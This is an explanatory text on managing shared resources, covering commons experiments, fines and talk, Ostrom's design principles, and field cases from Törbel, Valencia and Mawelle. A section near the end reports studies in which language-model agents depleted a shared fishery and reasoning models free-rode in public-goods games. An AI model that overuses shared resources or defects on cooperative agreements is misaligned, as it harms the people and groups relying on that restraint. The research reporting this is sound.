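In theory, globalization can raise or lower labor standards. In Im and McLaren's model in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, opening to trade makes a country richer, and richer countries want stricter standards, so every country chooses stricter standards than it would without trade. When more countries join the world economy, standards may get worse or better, depending on whom a country competes with. An earlier draft by Im and McLaren (2021) found no strong evidence in preliminary data that globalization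 affects standards.

### Environmental standards

A pollution haven is a place that attracts dirty industries through weak environmental rules. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor looked for the effect in American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. They compared American industries with one another, so anything that affected all of them equally could not explain the result. Net imports grew most in the industries where pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, those rising costs accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade.

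Strict pollution rules push some production abroad, which gives governments a motive to relax them. That motive has usually been too weak to make them do so. American factories' emissions of common air pollutants fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while their output rose. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that most of the fall came from making the same goods more cleanly, which they attributed mainly to tighter regulation. Moving dirty industries abroad accounted for much less of it. For most factories, the cost of pollution control matters much less than wages, transport or access to customers, so weakening the rules does little to attract them.

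Evidence from American states is mixed on whether regulators follow their competitors only toward laxer enforcement. Neal Woods (2006) found that states eased enforcement of surface mining rules when they were stricter than their competitors but did not tighten it when they were laxer, which is what a race to the bottom would predict. David Konisky (2007) found that states enforcing federal air, water and waste laws followed their competitors toward stricter enforcement as well as laxer.

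Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state whose strict limits on car exhaust spread to other states. It works because a government with a large market can make its rules a condition of sale there. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 300,000 of them in a state that requires a device costing $100. Making a separate version for that state would add $80 million a year to its costs. Fitting the device to the other 700,000 cars would add only $70 million, so every buyer gets the cleaner car. If the strict state bought only 100,000 cars, the separate version would be cheaper, and the carmaker would fit the device only to cars sold there. A carmaker that already meets the strict rule everywhere also has a reason to support it in other states, because the rule would impose the cost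 on rivals that don't yet meet it.

The effect is strongest for rules about the product itself. California can test the exhaust of a car from any country, but it can't tell from the car how the factory treated its workers or the nearby river. Buyers can still have some influence if they ask. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi cite a 2009 study by Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash, which found that better labour standards do pass from importing countries to their suppliers. A state or country with strict rules also needs the legal power to keep them. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled federal permission for three of California's newer vehicle rules, including its plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars.

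## How do people behave in commons experiments?

The standard model predicts that eight self-interested users will put 64 tokens into a shared resource, when 36 would earn the group the most. James Walker, Roy Gardner and Elinor Ostrom tested this prediction at Indiana University and published their first results in 1990. Students sat at separate terminals and could not talk. Each round, they decided how many of their 10 or 25 tokens to put into the resource, then learned the group's total but not what each person had put in. Sessions ran for 20 to 30 rounds and took no more than two hours.

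The groups overused the resource, and by the last round their totals were close to the prediction. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, list final-round totals of 60, 63 and 70 for groups whose members had 10 tokens each, and 63, 64 and 78 for groups whose members had 25. Small differences in these totals have a large effect on rent. A group at 60 keeps 56% of the possible rent, a group at 70 keeps 11%, and a group at 78 earns less than it would have by leaving the resource alone.

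Individuals did not behave as the model assumes, and hardly anyone put in the predicted 8 tokens. People added tokens while the resource paid well, drove the return down, pulled back and then started again. Ostrom reports that some players with 10 tokens put in all of them whenever the resource had paid more per token in the previous round than the 5 cents available outside it. This habit does far more damage when people have 25 tokens, because if only four of the eight put in everything, the total is already 100 and the group loses more than twice the rent it could have earned. This may be why groups with 25 tokens each did so much worse than groups with 10. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed simple artificial agents with such rules of thumb, and they produced the same swings and the same gap between the 10-token and 25-token groups.

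### Talk

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, then let groups talk, fine one another, or both. In theory, neither should change how selfish players behave. Nobody enforced the promises, and a selfish player has no reason to pay to fine someone else in the last round and therefore, reasoning backward, no reason to do so in any earlier round.

The table gives the results that Falk and colleagues and Ostrom (2005) report for players with 25 tokens each. Where a row has two figures, the published accounts differ, probably because they average over different rounds.

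| What the group could do | Share of possible rent | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither talk nor fine** | −3% or 21% | same |
| **Talk once** | 55% | same |
| **Talk before every round** | 62% or 73% | same |
| **Fine only** | 39% | gain wiped out |
| **Talk once, then fine** | 85% | 69% |
| **Talk and set their own fines** | 93% | not given |

With 10 tokens each, groups that talked before every round came close to 100%. They mostly agreed on how much each player would take and kept to it. Players took more than they had promised 5% of the time with 10 tokens (19 of 368 cases) and 13% of the time with 25. Players could tell from the group total that someone had cheated, but not who, so they scolded the cheat anonymously. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and remarks like this often got the cheat to return to the agreement.

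According to Janssen, Lee and Tyson, talk might help by giving people a sense of belonging to a group, teaching them how the game works, showing them who is likely to cooperate, letting them make commitments, and building norms. Learning the game can't fully explain the benefit. If it did, one discussion would help as much as many, but the effect of a single discussion tends to fade. When Rocco and Warglien (1995) repeated the experiment, talking by computer also helped less than talking face to face, though players could share the same information either way.

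Experiments provide strong evidence that talking helps people cooperate, but they probably overstate the effect a little. According to Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, most later experiments used the version with fewer tokens. Talking works almost perfectly in that version, but real fishing fleets usually have plenty of spare capacity, which makes them more like the groups with 25 tokens.

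Talk also works badly when some users are left out of it. Schmitt, Swope and Walker (2000) let only six of the eight players talk. When the other two could take as much as they liked, the groups kept 6% of the possible rent. When the experimenters limited those two to between 4 and 12 tokens, the groups kept 80%. The six could not tell whether the outsiders or their own members had caused a high total, so any of them could cheat and blame the outsiders. When the outsiders were unrestricted, the six reached agreement in fewer than a third of the rounds and broke the agreement half the time. A village that shares its fishing waters with outside boats has the same problem.

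### Fines

In the sanctioning sessions, players saw how much each of the others had put in. They could then pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. They did this often, mostly to the heaviest users, and more often when the fee was low. A few heavy users who had been fined retaliated by fining light users they suspected of having fined them.

Without discussion, fines left groups no better off, because the group lost both the fine and the fee for imposing it. If one player pays 10 cents to fine another 40, the group loses 50 cents, so the fine is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 50 cents in losses from later overuse. Fines worked better after a discussion. Groups then reached 85% of the possible rent, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines, compared with 55% for groups that had one discussion and no fines.

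The most quoted result is the 93% reached by groups that set their own fines. Ostrom gives no figure after costs, but these groups broke their agreements only 4% of the time, so the fines can't have cost them much. The fines may not fully explain the result, because all the players had taken part in earlier sessions, and groups willing to adopt a rule may be the ones that would have cooperated anyway. Only four of the six groups given the choice adopted fines. The other two reached 56%, and their players broke their promises 42% of the time. The average over all six groups is about 81% before costs, slightly below the 85% for groups whose fines the experimenters had imposed.

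Later studies were less favorable to fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* tested peer punishment in a game where, as in the Indiana one, the return from extra use keeps changing. Punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could also talk. Talking was much more effective. The order in which players could talk and punish also mattered. In *Covenants before the swords*, a study of groups whose members differed from one another, players who talked first used sanctions far less. Players who could punish first built up a history of sanctions and were then less likely to reach an agreement.

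Fines need not destroy money, though. For centuries, villages in the Italian Alps ran their commons under charters called *Carte di Regola*, which usually gave part of a fine to whoever reported the offence. Marco Casari and Charles Plott (2003) added this kind of reward to a version of the Indiana game. A player could pay to inspect another and keep the fine if that person had taken too much, so the group lost only the cost of inspection. Without sanctions, groups earned 28% of the best possible return. With strong sanctions they earned 94%, or 77% after inspection costs. Unlike the Indiana fines, these should work even among selfish people, because inspectors profit from catching heavy users. Some players also seemed to enjoy punishing others, and under these rules their spite helped limit overuse.

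### Punishing the wrong people

Much of punishment's reputation for promoting cooperation comes from public-goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund instead of how much to take. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6. Without punishment, most people contributed little or nothing by the end. When the same people could pay to punish one another, 82.5% contributed all their tokens in the last round.

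Players can punish more accurately in this game than on a commons. The group does best when everyone contributes all 20 tokens, so anyone who gives less is clearly holding back. On a commons, the best amount to take is somewhere between nothing and the maximum, and players who haven't agreed on an amount may not know whom to fine. That would also explain why talking helps so much on a commons, since it lets players agree on an amount.

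Even in the easier game, punishment does not work everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran it with students in 16 cities. In some, such as Boston and Copenhagen, people punished almost exclusively those who gave less than they did. In others, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, they also punished people who gave as much or more. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to about 6 in Athens. Some of this "antisocial" punishment was probably revenge. People often could not tell who had fined them, so they punished the most likely suspects, the high contributors.

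Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys found weaker disapproval of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. The data cover only 16 cities, and the participants were all students, so this pattern can't establish cause and effect. Still, it shows that the benefit of letting people punish each other can range from large to none, depending on the place.

### Selfish and fair-minded players

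Why do people overuse the resource when they can't talk, and then give up money to protect it when they can? Falk and colleagues explain both with the same assumption, that some people are selfish and others dislike unequal outcomes. They give a player's satisfaction as

own earnings − α × (average amount others are ahead) − β × (average amount others are behind)

Both averages include all the other players. Anyone who is not ahead counts as zero in the average for players ahead, and anyone who is not behind counts as zero in the average for players behind. For a selfish player, α and β are both zero. For the others, α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. A player with an α of 4 who is behind someone will give up $1 to take $1.25 from that person.

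When players can't communicate or fine each other, the selfish ones determine the outcome. Fair-minded players will hold back if the rest do, but not if someone else is profiting from their restraint. They can also overuse the resource as revenge, since at the equilibrium an extra token reduces their own earnings far less than it reduces the others'. Falk and colleagues show that a single selfish player is enough to rule out any equilibrium in which everyone holds back equally. If a quarter of people are selfish, only about one in ten groups of eight will have no selfish players. Better equilibria with unequal use exist, but they require more than half the group to be fair-minded and to have an unusually strong dislike of being ahead.

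Letting players fine each other at little cost to themselves reverses this, because fair-minded players can punish whoever is ahead without hurting everyone else. Selfish players hold back because they expect to be fined otherwise. Talk helps by letting fair-minded players assure each other that they will hold back. Two such players need only that assurance, because for them the prisoner's dilemma is really a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does.

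The theory fits the broad pattern well, but it wrongly predicts that nobody will pay $1 to fine someone $1, since that leaves the gap between their earnings unchanged. In one experiment with that price, 46.8% of cooperators punished defectors. People seem to punish unkind acts as well as unequal results.

### Voting on how much to take

A group can also decide together how much each member takes. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues tested this kind of decision in a game where restraint benefits only later groups. Five players shared a pool of 100 units and could take up to 20 each. The pool refilled for the next group if they took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, every later group got nothing.

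When players chose separately, the pool was almost always destroyed because a few players took too much, even though most took a sustainable amount. In another version, each of the five players voted for an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, vote. These groups consistently kept the pool going.

Arithmetic explains much of the vote's effect. Suppose 70% of people would take 10 units and the rest 20. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five players take 10, which happens 17% of the time. With the median rule, three are enough, which happens 84% of the time. But at 84% per group, the pool would have only a 41% chance of lasting through five groups in a row, and the real groups did better than that. People also asked for less when they voted. Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured people who were willing to hold back but feared that others would make it pointless.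 When the vote bound only some of the players, it did not save the pool.

When players can vote on rules, the hard part is passing a good one. In a commons game that Walker and colleagues ran in 2000, groups that agreed on a proposal came close to the highest possible group payoff, whether the vote required a majority or unanimity. Players agree much less often when their costs differ. Maria Velez and colleagues asked Colombian fishers to vote on enforcement in a similar game, and 80% did not support a level strong enough to deter cheating.

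### Investment games and request games

Between 1980 and 2021 researchers ran well over a hundred commons experiments. Many follow the Indiana design, known as the investment game, in which each extra token invested lowers everyone's return a little. Since 2000 more have used the request game, in which each player asks for an amount from a pool. Everyone gets what they asked for if the requests add up to no more than the pool holds, and otherwise nobody gets anything.

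Request games and investment games pose different problems. In a request game, five people who know that the pool holds 500 can ask for 100 each, and none of them gains by asking for more. They have to coordinate, but nobody has to give anything up. Success in a request game is therefore weaker evidence that people can resist temptation than success in an investment game is.

In the request game, uncertainty about the pool's size makes people ask for more, as it did in all 16 experiments that tested this. Self-interest can explain the effect without wishful thinking. Suppose the pool is equally likely to hold any amount from 100 to 900. The average is still 500, and a sole user would ask for 450. In equilibrium, five competing users ask for a total of 750 and get nothing about four times out of five, because each considers only the risk to his own share. The effect matters for fisheries,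 where nobody knows exactly how many fish there are.

Counting results across both types of game gives a rough idea of which rules help.

| Rule or feature | Experiments in which it clearly helped |
|---|---|
| **Talk** | 24 of 24 |
| **Information about overuse** | 8 of 10 |
| **An elected leader** | 3 of 3 |
| **Quotas with weak enforcement** | 2 of 6 |
| **Peer punishment without talk** | 1 of 7 |

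This count treats small and large effects alike, and several rows rest on very few experiments. The result for talk is still remarkable, because many teams have tested it and in theory talk should matter little.

Five of the seven experiments on group size found no significant effect, although the standard model predicts that the rent will fall steeply as a group grows. Almost all of the experiments compared groups of fewer than ten, and some let the players talk, so they don't test what happens among hundreds of boats.

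### People who live off a commons

American students may not behave like fishers or foresters. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas ran the game in rural Colombia with more than 200 villagers who used local forests for firewood, fibre and timber. Instead of allocating tokens, they chose how many months a year to spend gathering wood.

The villagers behaved much like the students. When they couldn't talk to each other, they overused the forest and earned 57.7% of the best possible return in the last rounds, compared with 76.1% when they could. These figures aren't comparable with the Indiana percentages because the payoff table was different. People who already shared a resource in real life, such as a mangrove, made better use of the discussions. Large differences in wealth within a group made discussion less effective.

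Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) also tested an outside rule that told each villager to spend just one month in the forest, the best amount for the group. In half the rounds the experimenter inspected one of the eight players at random and penalized any overuse, so each player had a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round. Standard theory predicts that even this weak enforcement should help, but villagers under the rule did worse than villagers who could only talk. The researchers concluded that the rule had crowded out concern for the group, as people began to weigh the gain from overuse against the risk of being caught. Each condition had only five groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but weakly enforced quotas also did poorly in the table.

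The Colombian sessions also partly address the concern about small stakes. At Indiana, a player with 10 tokens earned about 66 cents a round in equilibrium and 91 cents at the joint optimum, so full cooperation added only 25 cents, and keeping a promise cost little. The Colombian villagers earned about 7,900 pesos each, a little more than a day's wage, and could have earned 12,900. Talking still improved their results, though not to the near-perfect level that students with 10 tokens reached.

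Players competing for a day's wage have less at stake than people with a boat loan to repay or a hungry winter ahead, and an experiment of two or three hours can't show whether an agreement would last for years. In the Indiana game, the resource starts afresh every round, so nobody can ruin it for good. No new players arrive, and a player who resents a fine can't retaliate outside the game, for example by cutting someone's nets. Some of these differences make the laboratory results too optimistic. Others may make them too pessimistic, since neighbours who expect to deal with one another for decades have more reason to keep their word than strangers at a terminal.

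Researchers have also checked whether people who cooperate in the games do so at work. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) found that Brazilian fishers who were more cooperative in a public-goods game used nets and traps that let more young fish and shrimp escape. Other studies, including one of hunters and farmers in Bolivia, found no such link. The games are therefore better evidence about which rules change behaviour than about how a particular person will act.

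### AI agents in the same games

Some researchers have used AI to run a commons. Raphael Koster and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on data from human players. It handed out shares of a common pool, and the players chose how much to return with interest. The planner learned to give large shares when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to anyone who kept everything, which sustained the pool better than fixed rules did. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, got a similar result with simulated players on a network. Cooperation fell to almost nothing with equal shares, stayed at about half with shares in proportion to contributions, and rose to nearly 100% with a trained planner. However, their players followed a fixed formula, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave.

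In other studies, language models share the resource. The best-known early one is GovSim, by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024). In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If each copy takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time and each gets 120 tonnes in a year. If they empty it at once, each gets 20. Most models of the time emptied the lake or ran it down, and even the best kept the resource alive in fewer than 54% of runs. Collapse hurt the agents themselves, so the cause was mostly poor foresight rather than selfishness. They did better when the researchers prompted them to ask what would happen if everyone did the same.

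When Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated the study in 2025, large models could sustain the resource without the extra prompt, but small ones still needed it. In mixed groups, the stronger models led the weaker ones to take less.

Language models that reason before answering have tended to cooperate less in games that reward free riding. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025) had models choose whether to keep 100 points or put them into a fund that would be doubled and shared equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed 96% of the time, compared with 20% for the company's o1, which reasons at length first. Reasoning models from other companies showed the same tendency and were also less willing to punish free riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), reports similar results from a repeated game in which agents could choose to join a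 group that allowed sanctions. Some older models built up high levels of cooperation, while the o1 models struggled to.

All of these models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how current agents would behave. The difference between the games is likely to last longer. An agent that reasons well can see that emptying the lake will leave it with nothing, so better reasoning helps when restraint is in the agent's own interest. But such an agent can also see that it gains more by keeping a point than by sharing it. In that case, as with people, the outcome depends on what the agent cares about and whether the others can hold it to a promise.

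## When do communities manage a shared resource themselves?

Villagers in the Swiss Alps and farmers in eastern Spain have held one another to agreements about shared resources for more than five hundred years. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) set out to explain how. Most advisers at the time assumed that users could not restrain themselves, so they believed the resource had to be controlled by the state or divided among private owners.

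Ostrom worked mainly from detailed case studies by anthropologists, historians and others. For each case she asked how large and predictable the resource was, who used it, and which rules they actually followed, since these could differ a lot from the law. In the cases she counted as successes, users made and policed their own rules, and both the rules and the resource had lasted 100 to more than 1,000 years. She compared these with cases that had ended in violence, lost rent or a damaged resource. She strongly doubted that the successes were optimal.

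### An alp and a river

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their grainfields, gardens and hay meadows privately, but they share the forests and the high summer pasture, called the alp. In 1483 the villagers signed articles setting up an association to regulate both. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider the right to use the alp. A 1517 rule let each citizen graze only as many cows there as he could feed through the winter, and the anthropologist Robert Netting found the rule still in force in the 1970s.

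This rule discourages a herdsman from adding a cow, because he has to feed it hay through the winter as well as bear his share of the lost grass, and the hay comes from a limited area of meadow. The rule is easy to police because herdsmen count the cows as soon as the animals reach the alp, to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. An owner who hid a cow from the count would lose the cheese due for it. The official who fines a family for exceeding its quota keeps half the fine.

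The Swiss villagers know private property well but have chosen to keep their alpine pasture in common. Netting argued that common ownership suits land that yields little per hectare, yields it unreliably, and is useful only in large pieces. Four-fifths of Switzerland's alpine territory is common property of some kind.

Around Valencia, in eastern Spain, canals carry water from the Turia River to about 16,000 hectares of small farms. When water is low, as it usually is, it passes down each canal from farm to farm in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take all the water he needs, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready to open his gate, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, officials limit the length of each turn and give priority to the crops that most need water.

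Farmers on seven of the canals elect a chief officer for each, who must farm there himself. For centuries these officers have met as a court on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Nobody brings a lawyer, the officer from the canal in dispute doesn't judge the case, and the court decides on the spot.

Books recording fines from 1443 and 1486 survive for Castellón, which had a similar system. Ostrom estimates that its 1,000 or so irrigators had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8%. Guards surely missed some, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate would be only about 3%. The fines came to a few pennies at most, while stolen water could sometimes save a whole season's crop, so fear of the fine alone cannot explain why so few people stole.

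### Why people kept the rules

Ostrom's explanation is that each user promises to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most others do. Users then face the same stag hunt as patient herders who share a pasture indefinitely. Theorists had usually assumed that players learn without effort what the others are doing. They had also assumed that nobody would police a commons, because one person would do the work and everyone would share the benefit.

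Good rules reduce the effort of monitoring. In Valencia, the farmer next in line waits by the canal, where he can see whether the man ahead of him is wasting water. Patient users can sustain restraint even if they miss many cheats, and this farmer should miss few. Watching doesn't take him away from his work, since he is already there waiting for his turn.

Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, also managed their shared fishery themselves, using a rota (*Reflections on the Commons*, Ostrom, 1990). In the early 1970s about 100 of them were competing, sometimes violently, for the best spots. After a decade of trial and error, they settled on drawing lots for named sites each September and moving one site along every day. Anyone who takes a good site out of turn is likely to be caught by the fisher whose turn it is.

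Monitoring can also benefit the person who does it. In Castellón, the accuser kept a third of the fine and the canal's chief officer kept the rest. Even a farmer who catches nobody learns that others are keeping the rules, so he isn't a fool for keeping them himself.

Small fines make sense on this account. The trigger strategy ends cooperation at the first offence, so it would fail in any village where people are sometimes desperate. With a small fine, the offender learns that others noticed, and everyone else learns that cheats get caught. Penalties can then rise for repeat offenders, in some places as far as banishment. Villagers also adjust enforcement to circumstances. In Yamanaka, Japan, during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone broke the rules on cutting wood, and inspectors kept quiet because they thought the hardship would pass. In Shiwa, where one broken dike could do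 great harm during a drought, all the adult men patrolled every night.

Ostrom inferred these motives from rules and records, but concern for reputation could produce much the same behaviour. She replies that if reputation were enough, villagers would not have spent so much on guards. But a guard's report can itself damage a reputation, so the spending doesn't rule out reputation as the motive.

### The eight principles

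The specific rules varied too much from place to place to explain why these commons lasted. In Törbel, for example, rights belong to citizens, while in Valencia they belong to plots of land. Ostrom therefore looked for what the sets of rules had in common and listed eight "design principles".

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Clear boundaries** | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | Buying land in Törbel gives no right to the alp |
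| **2. Rules that fit** | Rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more | Törbel's owners usually contribute work or fees in proportion to their cattle |
| **3. A say in the rules** | Most users can take part in changing them | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes |
| **4. Monitoring** | The people who check on users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them | Valencia's farmers pay the guards who patrol the canals |
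| **5. Graduated penalties** | Penalties depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence | Castellón's fines varied with the offence |
| **6. Cheap ways to settle disputes** | Users can get a quick local decision | Valencia's court meets every week |
| **7. Freedom to organize** | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules | Turkish law gives fishing cooperatives a say over local arrangements |
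| **8. Nested organization** | Larger systems are run in layers | Valencia's canals have their own officers, who also meet to handle problems between canals |

She called the list speculative and was not yet willing to say that any of the principles was necessary.

### A fishery that failed

In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers hauled half-mile nets in from the beach. There was room for only two nets at a time, so the owners took turns in an elaborate order that gave each net a chance at the best site and the best hour. The anthropologist Paul Alexander saw no disputes about the order in two years, although three men were murdered in the village during his stay.

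The villagers could not control the number of nets. Each net had eight owners, so with 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the catch. If his two sons split that share, each got 1/320. If one son kept the share and the other joined in building a new net, each got 1/168. This nearly doubled the sons' income, but the new net lengthened the waits without increasing the total catch, so every other share lost about 5% of its value.

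A 1933 law limited the beach to the 32 nets then in use, but officials didn't enforce it. A new road and an ice factory helped raise the price of fish fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. After repeated petitions from the fishers, an official agreed to a limit of 77, which largely held until 1964. Then a local entrepreneur persuaded a member of parliament to help him register more nets, and a rival did the same through the opposition party. Together they added 24 nets to the existing 84.

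The other fishers found a way to keep the new nets out. One family owned shares in both net 84 and net 1, so when net 84's turn came, the family launched net 1 instead, restarting the sequence before net 85 could enter. This worked twice. In 1966 it led to a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 the average net went out only seven times a year.

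Mawelle's fishers understood the problem and had already followed complicated rules. Ostrom attributes the overcrowding to their lack of authority to close the beach, which means the first and seventh principles were not met. Rising prices and a growing population would have strained any limit, but the police kept the beach open despite the overcrowding.

### How well do the principles hold up?

The successful cases in Ostrom's book do not test her design principles, because she chose them for having endured and drew the principles from them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) rated 91 later studies from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from people without new field evidence.

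They also split three of the principles in two and recorded, for each of 77 cases, whether each principle was present and whether management succeeded. The table shows success rates calculated from their counts.

| Principle | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Cases with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Clear limits on who may use it** | 79% | 8% | 63 |
| **1. Clear limits of the resource** | 71% | 36% | 42 |
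| **2. Rules suit local conditions** | 80% | 0% | 30 |
| **2. Benefits match contributions** | 92% | 10% | 22 |
| **3. A say in the rules** | 74% | 27% | 49 |
| **4. Monitors present** | 76% | 14% | 63 |
| **4. Monitors answer to users** | 96% | 20% | 38 |
| **5. Graduated penalties** | 65% | 25% | 36 |
| **6. Cheap ways to settle disputes** | 76% | 25% | 42 |
| **7. Freedom to organize** | 68% | 30% | 51 |
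| **8. Nested organization** | 68% | 36% | 51 |

Every principle is associated with success, but the gaps probably exaggerate how much each one helps. The zero for rules that don't suit local conditions is based on five cases. Many case studies didn't mention every principle, and an author may be more likely to notice good monitoring in a village that is doing well. Villages that follow one principle may also follow several others, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) examined combinations of principles in 69 cases and found that which principles matter depends partly on the resource. Clear limits on who may use the resource mattered more for fish that move around, and monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation.

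Some critics think the first principle is too rigid. For example, herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, share overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as rain and grass shift. However, these critics do not want open access, and a rule about whom to ask for access is still a kind of boundary.

*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes Wai Fung Lam's comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some belonging to farmers and others to the government. The farmers built their dams from mud, trees and stones, but after allowing for size and terrain, Lam found that their systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food. Incentives may explain some of this. On the government-run Kirindi Oya scheme in Sri Lanka, another of the failures in the 1990 book, engineers earned more by building canals than by running them, and officials had pursued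 none of 200 reports of water theft. But farmers may also have kept control of the systems that were easiest to run, in ways that Lam's data did not capture.

### Does monitoring cause success?

Cox and colleagues describe two studies of Indian forests that show how correlations can mislead. One found that forests were in better condition where villages had hired a guard for more months. The other, which covered 95 forests, found that those with guards were in worse condition. According to the second study, villagers hire guards when their forest is already in poor condition, just as a town with more fires may employ more firefighters.

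*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) tested the motive behind monitoring in 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. A public-goods game identified conditional cooperators, members who contribute if others do, and a survey measured how much effort people put into monitoring. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had more success with their forests, and monitoring was a key way these members enforced the rules. This is the best direct evidence for Ostrom's account of why people comply, although living in a well-run group may itself make people more cooperative. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* takes account of how groups form, and finds that forests do best where groups have both formal rules and cooperative values, and that neither is enough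 alone.

To measure the effects of monitoring, Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) ran coordinated trials on forests, groundwater and surface water in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. They randomly assigned 400 communities to start monitoring and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 monitored regularly over the following year. On average across the six trials, people in the communities assigned to monitoring used the resource modestly less, knew more about it and were more satisfied with its management.

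The Peruvian trial had a larger effect at first. Communities in the Amazon received satellite alerts about possible clearing, and trained, paid members checked them on the ground. Slough, Jacob Kopas and Johannes Urpelainen (2021) estimated that this cut tree cover loss by 52% in the first year but by only 21% in the second.

These results are encouraging because outsiders started the monitoring, whereas Ostrom's villagers had developed their own. They also suggest that adding monitors helps much less than the gap between 14% and 76% in the table implies. A year is a short time, though, and monitoring may help more where users also set the rules and can punish people who break them.

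### Villages and oil companies

In Ostrom's later account, each user decides whether to help organize by comparing the gain from new rules with three costs: agreeing on the rules, changing how they use the resource, and policing the rules afterwards. The eight token users would each gain 24.5 a season by moving from equilibrium to the joint optimum, so they should organize if the three costs add up to less than that for each user. The gain is small if the resource is still plentiful or already ruined, or if people can easily earn a living elsewhere. The costs are lower if users trust one another, can see the state of the resource, and have run something together before.

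Oil companies in the United States often failed to agree to run a shared oil field as one business, even though they could all have earned much more that way. A field usually lies under land leased by several firms, and each owns whatever it pumps, so they race to drain it. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found in 1984 that firms cooperated voluntarily only when there were fewer than five of them, according to Gardner, Moore and Walker's *Governing a Groundwater Commons*. When there were ten or twelve, state law had to compel them. The hundreds of firms in the East Texas fields did not cooperate at all and apparently lost the entire rent, which is the oil's value beyond the cost of extracting it.

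Village evidence suggests that groups don't have to be tiny to govern a commons. Shui Yan Tang found no link between the number of users and performance among 37 farmer-run irrigation systems with 7 to 300 users each. Lam found none in Nepal, where systems had up to 475 users. Small groups even have a disadvantage, because a guard who costs 1,000 a year costs each household 50 in a group of 20 but only 10 in a group of 100. Arun Agrawal found that small forest groups were less able than medium-sized ones to do the monitoring they needed.

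The difference may lie in how easily people can measure what they have to divide. A village can divide a pasture by counting cows, or water by measuring fields. Oil firms have to divide a reserve that nobody can see, and each knows more about its own wells than about its rivals'. If ten firms each believe they hold 12% of the oil, their claims add up to 120%. Libecap and Wiggins argued in 1985 that such private information can delay agreement until much of the damage is done. Villagers also expect to go on living together, so they have more reason to protect their reputations than firms that will leave when the oil runs out.

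### Who gets left out

A commons can last for centuries and still treat some people badly. In some Japanese villages almost every household had rights to the common land, but in others only a few did. Bina Agarwal (2001) found that community forestry groups in India and Nepal often had few women as members. When such groups closed a forest to let it recover, women who gathered firewood there had to walk further or do without, a hardship that a count of the trees would not show.

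The third principle should prevent this, since it gives most users a say. But several critics cited by Cox and colleagues point out that powerful people can take control of a village assembly while keeping its form. "Most users" may also exclude the poorest, who have the least to fall back on.

Ostrom suggests that much depends on who has to enforce the rules. If the people who write the rules must also enforce them, harsh rules make more work for them, because those who lose out will cheat. The winners therefore have a selfish reason to offer the others something. They no longer have that reason when a government enforces the rules for them. Outside help can make a commons less fair, even if it makes the rules more effective.

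### Larger systems

Most of this evidence comes from places where users can meet face to face. Researchers such as Oran Young and Fikret Berkes doubt that the same principles apply to much larger systems. The usual reply is the eighth principle, that small groups can handle daily problems while a body above them deals with harm that one group does to another. Valencia's farmers settle turns on their own canal, while the officers of all seven canals decide together when low-water rules begin. The farmers on each canal therefore need to trust only a few other officers rather than thousands of other farmers.

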